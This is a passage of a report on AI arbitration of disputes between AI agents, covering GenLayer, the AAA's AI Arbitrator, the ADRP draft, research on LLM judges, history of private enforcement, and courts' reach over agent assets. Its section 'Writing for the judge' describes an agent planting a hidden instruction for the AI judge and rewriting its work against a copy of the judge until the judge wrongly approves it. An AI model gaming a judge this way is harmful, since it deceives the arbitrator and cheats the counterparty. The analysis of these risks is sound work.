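GenLayer replaces human jurors with validators, computers on its network that run AI models. The parties could write "accurate and natural" directly into what the company calls an Intelligent Contract. After a complaint, validators running different models would read the agreement and the descriptions and vote. GenLayer says the majority decides and that disputes can go through escalating appeals. The contract would then release the escrowed money according to the verdict.

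Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, reports the company's claim that an appeal can involve up to 1,500 AI validators and still produce a verdict in minutes. The claim describes capacity and doesn't show how many disputes anyone has brought. One of the podcast's guests wants to connect his project to GenLayer "once both go live", so the network was apparently not yet fully running.

GenLayer compares itself with courts that take 344 days on average and cost at least $100,000, a comparison that leaves out small-claims courts. For a $200 claim, the usual alternative to cheap AI arbitration would be writing off the money.

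On 10 July 2026, the GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard that links existing tools for agent identification, negotiation, payment and dispute resolution. GenLayer, Kleros and UMA handle the disputes. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) names the exchange OKX among the members but gives no number of cases. It also discloses a business connection to one of the companies it covers. Joining a standard requires little of a company, so the list of members is weak evidence that agents are using it.

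### A draft for a human to sign

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched their AI Arbitrator, which they trained on more than 1,500 construction awards. As of February 2026, it took only low-value, two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The translation dispute wouldn't have qualified, though the association planned to add other industries that year.

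If the association accepted it, both businesses would have to agree to use the tool. They would upload their claims and documents, and the AI model would summarise them so that each side could correct mistakes. The model would then assess the evidence and draft an award. A human arbitrator would review the draft, change it where necessary and sign it. The signed award is final, and a court can normally set it aside only on narrow grounds. If the translation business didn't pay, the retailer would need a court to enforce the award. Akin Gump warns that using AI might give the loser new grounds to object.

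The association says that trials produced decisions 20–25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. It also projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40–50% faster, or about twice the improvement in the trials. Even at that speed, human review would make the system much slower than GenLayer, which promises decisions in minutes.

### Valid proof of bad work

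Agent B might be able to prove, with a valid cryptographic signature at each step, that it translated every description and sent the files on time. Stone (2026), in *ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol), points out that such a proof shows what an agent did but not that its work satisfied the contract. *ADRP* is a draft submitted in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one expires on 27 October 2026 unless renewed. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the first arbitrators.

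The draft lets code settle disputes about broken signatures or expired permissions. Disputes about quality go to arbitrators unless the parties have agreed on tests that a program can run. A program could check that no description was empty and that each had the right format, and the contract could mark style as a matter for human review. Agents could flag a problem, but only the businesses behind them could file a claim. The value of the deal would largely determine the procedure:

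| | Deals up to $1,000 | Larger deals |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel of AI models with checkers | A panel of people |
| Deadline for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of the deal's value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the deal's value, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Appeal | Five new arbitrators | Five new arbitrators and a legal review |

The translation job is worth $5,000, so people would decide the dispute and the retailer would pay a $500 fee to pursue $200. It would get the fee back if it won. If it lost, it would forfeit half the fee for a complaint with new evidence and all of it for a frivolous one. With a 60% chance of winning, the retailer would gain an average of $20 at best, and would lose an average of $80 if the panel treated every failed complaint as frivolous. The arbitrators' own charges would make both figures worse.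 If the retailer had split the job into ten orders of $500, an AI panel would decide and the fee would be only $50.

A ruling can divide the escrow, so the panel could return 4% of the price, or $200, but the panel couldn't make agent B redo the work. If the arbitrators missed their deadline, the buyer would automatically get a refund, which would give a dishonest buyer a reason to overload them.

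Stone also tries to make up for the shortage of public rulings in private systems. The protocol would index every ruling by contract type and require later arbitrators to follow earlier ones or explain why their case was different. The first version would store the rulings, and tools to search and cite them would come later.

### How well models judge

Cheap, fast arbitration is of little use if the decision depends on how someone words the question. Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, describes an experiment in which Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 wordings each and found that the answers changed with the wording. In the translation dispute, the retailer might win if the AI were asked whether the text sounded stiff and lose if it were asked whether the text was acceptable.

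Kieffaber accepts Choi's conclusion that such models are bad judges, but promotes a different kind of AI called Arbitrus, which he helped build. Arbitrus gave the same answer to every wording in a smaller version of Choi's test. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, since a program that always ruled for the seller would also be consistent. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, object that Choi gave his models shortened scenarios and didn't let them reason before answering. They add that, in the same study, people's answers varied even more than the models'.

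Models may follow clear rules more strictly than human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o but sympathy didn't, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. In April 2026, Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

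Two businesses with a detailed contract might well prefer a strict judge, but strictness doesn't help much with a word like "natural", which could mean free of mistakes or as lively as a local advertisement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can settle on one meaning of a contested word and present it as fact, so that nobody considers the alternatives. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models' answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language were at best moderately correlated with people's. The businesses could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance to have native speakers rate a sample.

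Older models also had trouble writing sound judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% for factual accuracy but under 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", so a human arbitrator who has to approve an AI draft could miss its errors by reading too quickly. Better models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

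Arbel and Hoffman's results with newer models are much more encouraging. They took three real contracts, hid one clause of each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. In one, a musician cancels a concert after a fall, and the reader must decide whether the booking agency still earns its commission. With four possible answers, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, were right 88% of the time.

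The models did almost as well, at 87%, on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. But they relied heavily on what businesses usually agree to. In the three original disputes, they were right 68% of the time even without the contract. In the larger set, they were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed usual practice and 60% when it didn't. Another model classified the clauses as usual or unusual, so that comparison is rough.

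The difference matters because AI agents may make new kinds of deals that have no usual practice to follow. If a judge ruled correctly 87% of the time, whichever side deserved to win, escrow alone would make honest translation more profitable than cheating. If the judge were right only 60% of the time, any bond that deterred cheats would also drive honest sellers away.

Arbel and Hoffman would keep human judges but let each side in a lawsuit submit a model's prediction as evidence, disclose the model and prompt, and challenge the other side's results. They are more open to AI arbitrators in low-stakes disputes, because the parties choose their arbitrator and the savings could be large.

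### Ninety-nine complaints about an exchange

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros jurors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, and two colleagues, reports what happened when AI models decided 99 of those cases. The team gave each model the same files, instructions and rules as the human jurors. All three models date from 2026:

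| Model | Cases the customer won |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 of 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 of 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 99 |

The two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, agreed in 88 cases, or 89%. Always ruling for Lemon would have matched Opus 4.7 almost as often, in 86% of cases. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, only 4 still won under Opus 4.8.

Ten of the eleven changed decisions favoured Lemon. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The models' written reasoning suggests that they differed in how much proof they required from the customer. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had approved it. Opus 4.7 thought this was enough to find fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak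 but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

The test can't show which model was right, because nobody knows the true answer in these cases. The human jurors' decisions were closer to Opus 4.7's, but Kleros pays jurors to agree with one another, so their decisions aren't a perfect standard.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

Ast and his colleagues recommend panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to offset individual models' biases. Their business sells decisions by panels, but the idea is reasonable. If judges make mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one judge.

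AI models often make the same mistakes. In Arbel and Hoffman's set of 119 contracts, all six models got the same five wrong, and on each of those five at least four models chose the same wrong answer. If each model had independently been wrong 13% of the time, only about one in 1,700 studies of this size would include even one contract that all six got wrong. Some contracts are harder than others, which would lead human judges to make the same mistakes too. Whatever the reason, adding more models helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

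Those five contracts are 4.2% of the total. Suppose that every model gives the same wrong answer in 4.2% of disputes and makes independent mistakes in the rest, while each model is still wrong 13% of the time overall:

| Size of panel | Chance of a wrong verdict if all mistakes are independent | Chance of a wrong verdict with the shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 6.5% |
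| 5 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| About 1,500 | Almost 0% | 4.2% |

Most of the benefit of adding models to a panel comes from the first few. An appeal to 1,500 validators would cost far more than a panel of five and barely improve the verdict. If most validators ran one of a few popular models, there would be even fewer independent opinions.

Better models would make fewer mistakes, but different models could still make the same ones. In one of Arbel and Hoffman's disputes, a drinks company refused to pay for bottles that its supplier had made in reliance on a forecast. In 84 runs, the models correctly decided that the company had to pay, but chose the wrong price every time. In 81 of those runs, they chose the ordinary contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document. People did much better on the price question. Including a few people on the panel could therefore improve its decisions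 more than adding another hundred models.

### Writing for the judge

Agent B controls the text that the AI judge will read, so it could hide an instruction in a product description telling the judge to rule that the translation is natural. A human juror would disregard the instruction, but a model might follow it. More capable models may learn to ignore such instructions, and the system can remove hidden text before the judge reads it.

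Polishing the text for a particular judge is harder to prevent. Suppose agent B knows which model will decide the dispute and has a copy of that model. If the model wrongly approves a stiff translation 10% of the time, and the result for each rewrite is independent, agent B has an 88% chance of finding a version the model approves within 20 tries. It can do this before delivery, and no single file will look suspicious.

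The parties can do the same with their arguments. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) considers the risk that lawyers will start with the answer they want and look for a prompt that produces it, and suggests comparing several models' responses. Choosing the judge at random after delivery would also help, because agent B would have to write something that satisfied many different models. Improving the translation might then be easier than gaming the judges. But agent B could still exploit mistakes that the models share.

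A better judge would approve fewer bad translations, but agent B could use a better model to write them. Improvements in AI therefore don't clearly favour the judge, except where checking the work is much easier than faking it.

### Who picks the model

The Lemon test would give the exchange an obvious reason to prefer ChatGPT 5.5 and its customers an obvious reason to object. Arbel and Hoffman expect businesses to write "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the model, its version and the instructions it will receive. Before signing, both sides could ask the model how it would resolve likely disputes. If its answer about mistakes in the source text surprised the retailer, the parties could add a sentence about wrong voltages. Asking in advance would partly make up for the lack of published rulings.

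The model's version matters as much as its name. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names a model without a version should include later versions, as clauses that refer to technical standards often do. Under that reading, if the clause had named Claude Opus, the wins for Lemon's customers would have fallen from 14 to 5 when the new version arrived, even though the contract had not changed. Naming an exact version avoids this, but the provider may withdraw that version before a dispute arises.

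Using a panel doesn't settle who should judge, because someone has to choose its members. If the three models in the Lemon test had voted as a panel, customers would have won between 4 and 7 of the 99 cases, depending on how ChatGPT's three decisions overlapped with Claude's. A business that couldn't choose the judge could still try to influence the list the system chose from.

The companies that train the models also have their own interests, as *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) points out. If agent B ran on a model from the same company as the judge, the retailer might reasonably ask for another judge. Ast and his colleagues suggest approved lists of models, a duty to disclose the version used and a procedure for challenging it.

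More capable models wouldn't eliminate this problem. The two versions of Claude differed on how much proof a customer needed, and reasonable people can disagree about that too. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner therefore treats the choice of model as an exercise of legal judgment. The parties can settle some of these questions themselves by stating who has to prove what. The retailer and the translation business could also agree on a lower price if they knew a judge tended to favour sellers. Lemon's customers have less room to bargain because the exchange writes the terms, and they can only accept them or go elsewhere.

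## Whether private enforcement has worked without courts behind it

An AI arbitrator can order the translation business to refund $200, but the order has little effect if the business ignores it and the money isn't in escrow. Merchants had this problem long before computers, and some trading groups are famous for solving it without a state. Their records show what made private penalties work, but also that courts were nearby in each of the best-known cases.

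### A judge with no police

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask why medieval merchants would obey judges who couldn't force anyone to pay. A merchant could sell poor cloth at a fair, go home and never come back.

Suppose honest trade earns each side $100, cheating an honest partner earns $300, and refusing to trade earns nothing. Each trader meets a new partner every time and knows nothing about that partner's past. Everyone then cheats, because no later partner will find out. A boycott would stop the cheats if everyone knew who they were, but keeping a large community of merchants informed about one another would cost too much.

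A judge can make a boycott practical by keeping a list of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to check whether the other is on the list, and refuses to deal with anyone who is. A trader who gets cheated can pay a second fee to complain, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. A cheat who refuses stays on the list and never trades again. Some traders might skip the check and rely on others to do it. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge prevents this by hearing complaints only from traders who checked first, so a trader who skips the check can be cheated without penalty.

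Measure all amounts in units of the profit from one honest trade. Let α be the profit from cheating an honest partner, Q the fee for checking and C the fee for complaining. Let J be the damages and f(J) what it costs the cheat to pay them, which may exceed J if the cheat has to sell land in a hurry. Let δ be the weight a trader gives the next deal relative to this one, which can be read as the chance that there will be a next deal. The system keeps traders honest if and only if

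(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The value of all future honest trade, minus checking fees, must be at least the cost of paying the damages, or the cheat will leave without paying. The damages must also cancel the extra profit from cheating and be large enough that the victim bothers to complain.

In the dollar example, with a $50 fee for complaining, traders need these chances of another deal:

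| Fee for checking a partner | If the judge is honest | If the judge might demand bribes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 76% |
| $50 | 80% | 83% |
| $90 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| $100 | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |

Expensive complaints cause a similar problem. If a complaint cost $500, the damages would have to be at least $500 to be worth pursuing, and the required chance would rise from 69% to 85% even with a $10 check and an honest judge.

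The last column covers a judge who threatens to put an honest trader on the list unless the trader pays. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can safely refuse if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand forever. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. They think it is harder to stop a real cheat from bribing the judge to hide a judgment. With a clean record, the cheat would make $290 from the next victim after paying for the check, and could share it with the judge. A public ledger would stop the judge from deleting a judgment, but the judge could still fail to record it in the first place.

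The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, inspired the model, but they are poor evidence for trade without courts. Milgrom and colleagues themselves say that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions enforced contracts there. An article republished by Naked Capitalism (2015) adds that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court operated throughout. The model's mathematics can still be right, but evidence that such a system works in practice must come from elsewhere.

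### A photograph on the wall

New York's diamond dealers come closer to private enforcement without courts. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Dealers often sold stones on credit, and a handshake with the words "mazel u'broche" was enough to bind them. Members had to bring their disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, and risked a fine or expulsion if they sued instead.

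Dealers had good reasons to avoid the courts. A lawsuit in New York could take up to three years, and a dealer with most of his money tied up in an unpaid sale might have to stop trading in the meantime. Judges also rarely awarded lost profits, which they considered speculative.

Members filed around 150 disputes a year. Bernstein reports that an estimated 85% settled in compulsory conciliation, which would leave about 22 unsettled, but also reports that 30 to 40 went to judgment. The two figures don't quite match, but by either one, most disputes ended without a ruling.

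If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the whole case secret. If he hadn't complied within ten working days, it posted the decision on the wall with his photograph and told the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Exclusion was a serious threat because members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

The club had much less power when its members' grievance had nothing to do with honesty. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for remarks to the press about the trade's ethics. Bernstein says the real reason was his published list of diamond prices, which the club opposed. Rapaport challenged the expulsion in court, settled, and regained his membership. By the time Bernstein wrote, Rapaport was one of the club's arbitrators and dealers around the world used his list. Traders will shun someone who doesn't pay because dealing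 with that person is risky, but they have less reason to shun someone who is merely unpopular with the committee.

Courts also supported the club. If a member tried to sue another, the judge would refuse the case and send both back to arbitration. The winner of an arbitration could ask a New York court to confirm the award, and the club's rules then added 15% to the loser's bill for legal costs. Winners rarely needed to do this, partly because a court case would have made the loser's default public. Orthodox dealers faced a further threat from rabbinical courts, which could ban them from the Jewish community.

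The cotton trade has a similar system. Bernstein's study describes private tribunals that have operated since the mid-1800s, write opinions explaining their decisions, and get prompt compliance from losers. The diamond network has fared less well. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how cheaper workers in India and direct sales by De Beers, the largest supplier, have put pressure on it. A club can't enforce its rules by threatening exclusion if traders can do business without it.

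### Letters from Cairo

The Maghribi traders are the best-known and most disputed example of trade without courts. They were Jewish merchants, originally from the western Muslim world, who shipped goods around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo might ask an agent in Palermo to sell his goods, but he couldn't see what price the agent received. Hundreds of the traders' letters survive because a Cairo synagogue stored old papers that might contain the name of God.

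In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) defends a theory he proposed more than twenty years earlier, that the traders' agents stayed honest because a cheat would lose business with the whole group. Merchants hired only one another, paid agents enough to make honesty worthwhile, and refused to hire known cheats. If a cheat later traded on his own account, others could cheat him without harming their own reputations. Greif's main example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. After a rumour spread that he had embezzled another trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

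Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, found references to courts throughout the same letters. Maghribi traders registered partnerships with courts, had them certify business letters, and pursued debtors before Jewish and Muslim judges. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. News also travelled too slowly for a prompt boycott. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders didn't always believe what they heard, either. One merchant in Sicily told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him "had I listened to what people say".

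Greif replied that he had always acknowledged the courts. In his critics' sources, he counted only four lawsuits about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts, with one case cited repeatedly. He also found that at most 10 of the 550 or more partners and agents in those sources were Muslims, so the group did deal mostly with its own members. By then Edwards and Ogilvie had softened their position somewhat, and argued that the surviving documents couldn't show how much the traders relied on the law.

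Bernstein (2019) reports in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* that historians know of no case in which the community excluded a full merchant, which also counts against Greif. But she thinks private enforcement could still have worked, because the traders in each port knew one another well and a few links between ports would have carried news of cheating far enough to make agents careful. Her account shows that traders could have relied on reputation to prevent cheating with little help from courts, but it does not show that they did.

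Greif's count of four lawsuits also doesn't settle whether private enforcement worked without courts. If agents knew that a merchant could sue them, many would have paid to avoid a lawsuit.

### How unused courts affect a bargain

Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser named this effect in a 1979 article on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*. Most divorcing couples settle without asking a judge to decide, but each spouse knows roughly what a judge would order and so has little reason to accept much less.

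The retailer and the translation business would bargain in the same way. Suppose the retailer claims $5,000 and has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would spend $1,000 on a lawsuit. The retailer would gain an average of $2,000 by going to court, and the business would lose an average of $4,000. Any settlement between those two figures is better for both. If the court closed and nothing replaced it, the business could offer nothing, and the retailer would have to accept that.

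The threat of private arbitration can lead parties to settle, just as the threat of a lawsuit can, if the loser expects to forfeit a bond or future customers. So if AI agents filed no lawsuits, courts might still be influencing every settlement, or they might have become irrelevant. To tell which, an observer would have to know whether the losing side feared a court judgment or these private penalties.

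### Turning an award into a judgment

Commercial arbitration today depends on courts to enforce its awards. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a US law of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award. The judge doesn't rehear the case. Unless the loser can prove a serious defect, such as a biased arbitrator or a decision on something the parties never submitted, the award becomes a court judgment, which the winner can use to take money from the loser's bank account.

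The New York Convention of 1958 extends court enforcement of arbitration awards across borders. If a retailer in Ohio wins an award against a translation business in Portugal, the retailer can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a Portuguese court. The court must enforce the award unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as when the business never received notice of the proceedings or when payment would violate Portugal's public policy. No treaty on ordinary court judgments has nearly as many members, so an award is often easier to enforce abroad than a judgment.

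Many losers pay before the winner has to do any of this. The diamond club issued perhaps 20 to 40 rulings a year, and winners rarely went to court to have them confirmed. But the club could exclude a loser from his trade, so its record is a poor guide to how businesses that may never deal with each other again would behave. Arbitration is usually confidential, so it is hard to count how often losers elsewhere pay voluntarily.

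### An award that nobody signed

It is unclear whether a US court would confirm an award made entirely by AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, considers such an award questionable if no human approves it. She adds that the Federal Arbitration Act essentially requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which would help two businesses that had knowingly chosen an AI judge. David Horton, another law professor, says courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

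In an early test, John LaPaglia, who had brought a claim against the games company Valve, accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide it. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025, partly because the dispute was worth less than the $75,000 generally required for such cases in federal court. The case did not settle whether an arbitrator may use AI this way. A retailer with a $5,000 domestic award would probably have to use a state court for the same reason LaPaglia's petition fell short. States may also make their own rules. The California Senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would stop arbitrators from handing decisions to generative AI, although Horton thinks federal law might override an outright ban.

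The American Arbitration Association avoids the problem by having a person review and sign what its AI Arbitrator drafts. Its rules limit these cases to $25,000, according to Gonzalez, Rosenthal and Zavala (2026) in *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*. A signature doesn't make an award enforceable if the loser never properly agreed to arbitrate. Gonzalez and colleagues report that in 2024 a Canadian appeal court found the arbitration clause in the terms of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance unconscionable. A signature also doesn't help a winner who can't identify the person behind an anonymous blockchain account.

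Whether a court would confirm the award matters much less when the money is already in escrow, because a smart contract can pay out without court confirmation. If the contract paid the retailer the $5,000 price and a $2,000 bond, the translation business would have to sue to get its money back. The business might argue that the AI's decision had no legal force. The retailer could answer that both sides had agreed to let that decision control the payment, whether or not it legally counts as arbitration.

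Escrow can pay an award only up to the amount deposited. If the arbitrator also held the translation business responsible for $4,000 of returned goods, the total would be $9,000, and the retailer would still have to collect the $2,000 not covered by the escrow. It might need a court to do that, and the court would have to accept the award. The two businesses could avoid this problem by depositing more money at the start or by paying a person to review and sign the award.

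### What carries over to AI agents

Human history is good evidence that private penalties can settle most disputes in a trade, but weak evidence that they can do so when no court is available. AI agents should meet some of the conditions for private enforcement more easily than people do. They can check a registry before every deal for almost nothing, and busy agents can expect many more deals. If checking is free, honesty in the earlier example requires only a 67% chance of another deal.

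Software agents' ability to check partners easily also weakens an old argument for state courts. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states took over contract enforcement because seizing a cheat's property took less effort than having every merchant check every partner. Software agents would save very little effort by avoiding those checks.

Agents can send each other messages in a fraction of a second instead of a year, but false accusations would travel just as fast, and software can produce thousands of them. The agents would still need someone to decide which complaints were justified before a name went on the list.

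Excluding cheaters is harder to reproduce among AI agents. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a small fair competing with Champagne would attract merchants who planned to cheat once and return to the main fair. An AI agent could switch marketplaces even more easily. Rival registries would have to honour one another's bans, as the diamond exchanges did, but a registry short of customers would have an incentive to admit banned agents.

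Exclusion also hurts more when a trader has money with other members. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribi traders who appeared repeatedly worked both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 21% in Genoa. If such a trader cheated, the others could refuse to pay what they owed him. An AI agent that both bought and sold in one market could lose money in the same way, but one that only sold translations and withdrew its earnings every night would have little to lose.

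The diamond club's photograph worked because a dealer couldn't change his face, but an agent can change its name unless a registry ties it to an owner. The club also required any member who brought in an out-of-town dealer to guarantee that dealer's debts. A registry could require owners to do the same for their agents' debts, so that the penalties would fall on someone who couldn't simply disappear.

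Much of what held the dealers together has no counterpart among software agents. Their club had a synagogue and kosher restaurants, sent committees to visit sick members, and arranged holidays for their families. A dealer who cheated risked losing all of this as well as his income. Agents would need to post larger bonds to make up for the missing social penalty.

Even the diamond club had trouble with members who had nothing left to lose. It preferred suspension to expulsion, partly because an expelled dealer might as well fight it in court. An agent whose owner plans to shut it down next week similarly has no future trade to protect, so its last customers would want a deposit or an owner they could sue.

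## Whether states could still reach agents and their assets

Suppose agent B delivers gibberish, collects the $5,000 and keeps it in a wallet on a blockchain. The retailer sues the translation business and wins. The judge can't make the blockchain, which moves assets only when it receives the right cryptographic signature, return the money. But the judge can give orders to the people and companies that agent B needs to keep running and to spend what it earns.

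### Whom a court can give orders to

The simplest target is the owner. A court can take $5,000 from the translation business's bank account without touching the wallet. If the account is empty, the court can order a director to hand over the wallet's key, and can fine or jail a director who refuses. After agents acted without permission in 2026, authorities questioned the companies that ran them.

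Threatening the director wouldn't help if agent B created the key and never showed it to anyone. The court could have the agent shut down, but then nobody could sign a transfer of the money, so the retailer still wouldn't get paid.

Courts can also give orders to exchanges, which swap digital currency for ordinary money. Large exchanges check their customers' identities, so a judge can freeze an account there much as he or she could freeze a bank account. An agent could avoid exchanges by spending its digital currency directly, for example on computing. But the company selling the computing has to pay for electricity and staff, and will probably change some of that currency into dollars to do so.

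Agent B also has to run on somebody's computers. A court can order a cloud company to suspend the agent, which stops it but doesn't recover any assets. The most capable models need specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and they often run in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, so a government can find them. It would be much harder to find a small model on an ordinary office computer, or to stop an agent with copies in ten countries.

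Courts have the most control over physical goods. If a token represents 1,000 kettles, its holder still needs a warehouse operator to release them, and the operator will normally obey a judge who says the kettles belong to someone else. A court could also order a change to the land records for the South Carolina house that its owner sold as an NFT, even if the blockchain showed a different owner.

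### Coins that the issuer can freeze

Agents could keep their money in bitcoin or ether, which no company issues. But most businesses want a currency with a steady price. Stablecoins are digital currencies designed to hold a steady price, usually one dollar. Companies issue the most widely used stablecoins and promise to buy them back at that price. Each issuer also controls the smart contract that records who holds its coins, so it can build in the ability to freeze coins in anyone's wallet.

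Payment systems built for agents rely heavily on these coins. Circle's contest on Moltbook used its stablecoin USDC. Most payments through x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase launched in 2025 to let software pay for web services, also use USDC. There are no reliable figures for these coins' share of all agent spending. Many agents instead pay with their owner's card or bank account, which courts already know how to freeze.

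Under the US *GENIUS Act* (2025), which takes effect by January 2027, licensed issuers may issue stablecoins only if they have the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and will comply with it. Such an order can require an issuer to seize, freeze or burn (permanently destroy) coins, or to prevent their transfer. It must identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. Exchanges can't offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the US unless that company can and will obey such orders too.

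Agent B would probably get its coins from a customer and never deal with the issuer. In April 2026, two offices of the US Treasury proposed rules that cover this situation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that issuers would have to obey orders about coins that had passed to later holders. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example.

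Some issuers can already block or freeze transactions through smart contracts, the Treasury's proposal notes, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Proposes Anti-Money Laundering and Sanctions Compliance Rules*. The proposed rules would take effect 12 months after the Treasury publishes a final version. Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* reports that the Treasury was taking comments until 9 June 2026, so the rules can't apply before mid-2027.

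Keeping the coins in its own wallet wouldn't protect agent B. The act exempts some transfers through such wallets from its limits on issuing and selling stablecoins, but the issuer must still obey orders.

The act is better suited to prosecutors pursuing stolen money, however, and might give the retailer little help. A lawful order must come from a court or federal agency under federal law, and a dispute over bad translations would normally go to a state court under state law. That court could still try to order a freeze under its ordinary powers, but the act doesn't clearly require issuers to be ready to comply.

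A freeze can also hurt people outside the dispute, because issuers usually freeze a whole blockchain address. If 1,000 translation deals shared one escrow program at one address, freezing that address over a single $5,000 claim would lock up the money in all of them.

Agent B could avoid a freeze by swapping its stablecoins for ether, which takes seconds, as soon as a dispute looked likely. A 10% fall in ether's price would then cost it $500, a quarter of the $2,000 profit on an honest job. Many sellers would accept that risk for an hour, but fewer would want to keep all their savings in ether.

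### Taking back a thief's vault

In 2023, an English court order led to the recovery of stolen assets from a smart contract without the thief's key. The thief had taken about 120,000 ether, then worth $325 million, from Wormhole, a link between blockchains, in February 2022. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the money. The thief kept moving the stolen assets and eventually put some into two vaults on Oasis, an application for borrowing against digital assets.

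Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023) uses the public ledger to reconstruct how the stolen funds were recovered. The thief had turned on Oasis's automation service, which gave an upgradable contract access to the thief's vaults. Any 4 of 12 keyholders could approve changes to that contract. On 21 February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The same day, a new wallet was added to the list of keyholders, and it then moved the thief's collateral and loans into its own vaults. After someone repaid about $80 million of the loans, the wallet could withdraw collateral worth $218 million, a net recovery of about $140 million. Blockworks thinks Jump probably controlled the wallet, but neither Jump nor Oasis confirmed it.

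Oasis said that outside security researchers had recently told it about a previously unknown weakness in the keyholders' access (CoinDesk, 2023). It stressed that this access existed only to protect users. But if an operator can change a contract in an emergency, a court can order it to use that power for another purpose.

The recovery was possible because the thief used an application with an upgradable contract and an operator that would obey an English judge. If the thief had kept plain ether in a private wallet, Oasis could not have recovered it. The recovery also came more than a year after the theft and required $80 million up front, so it was worth arranging for $140 million but would not be for $5,000.

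### Programs that nobody controls

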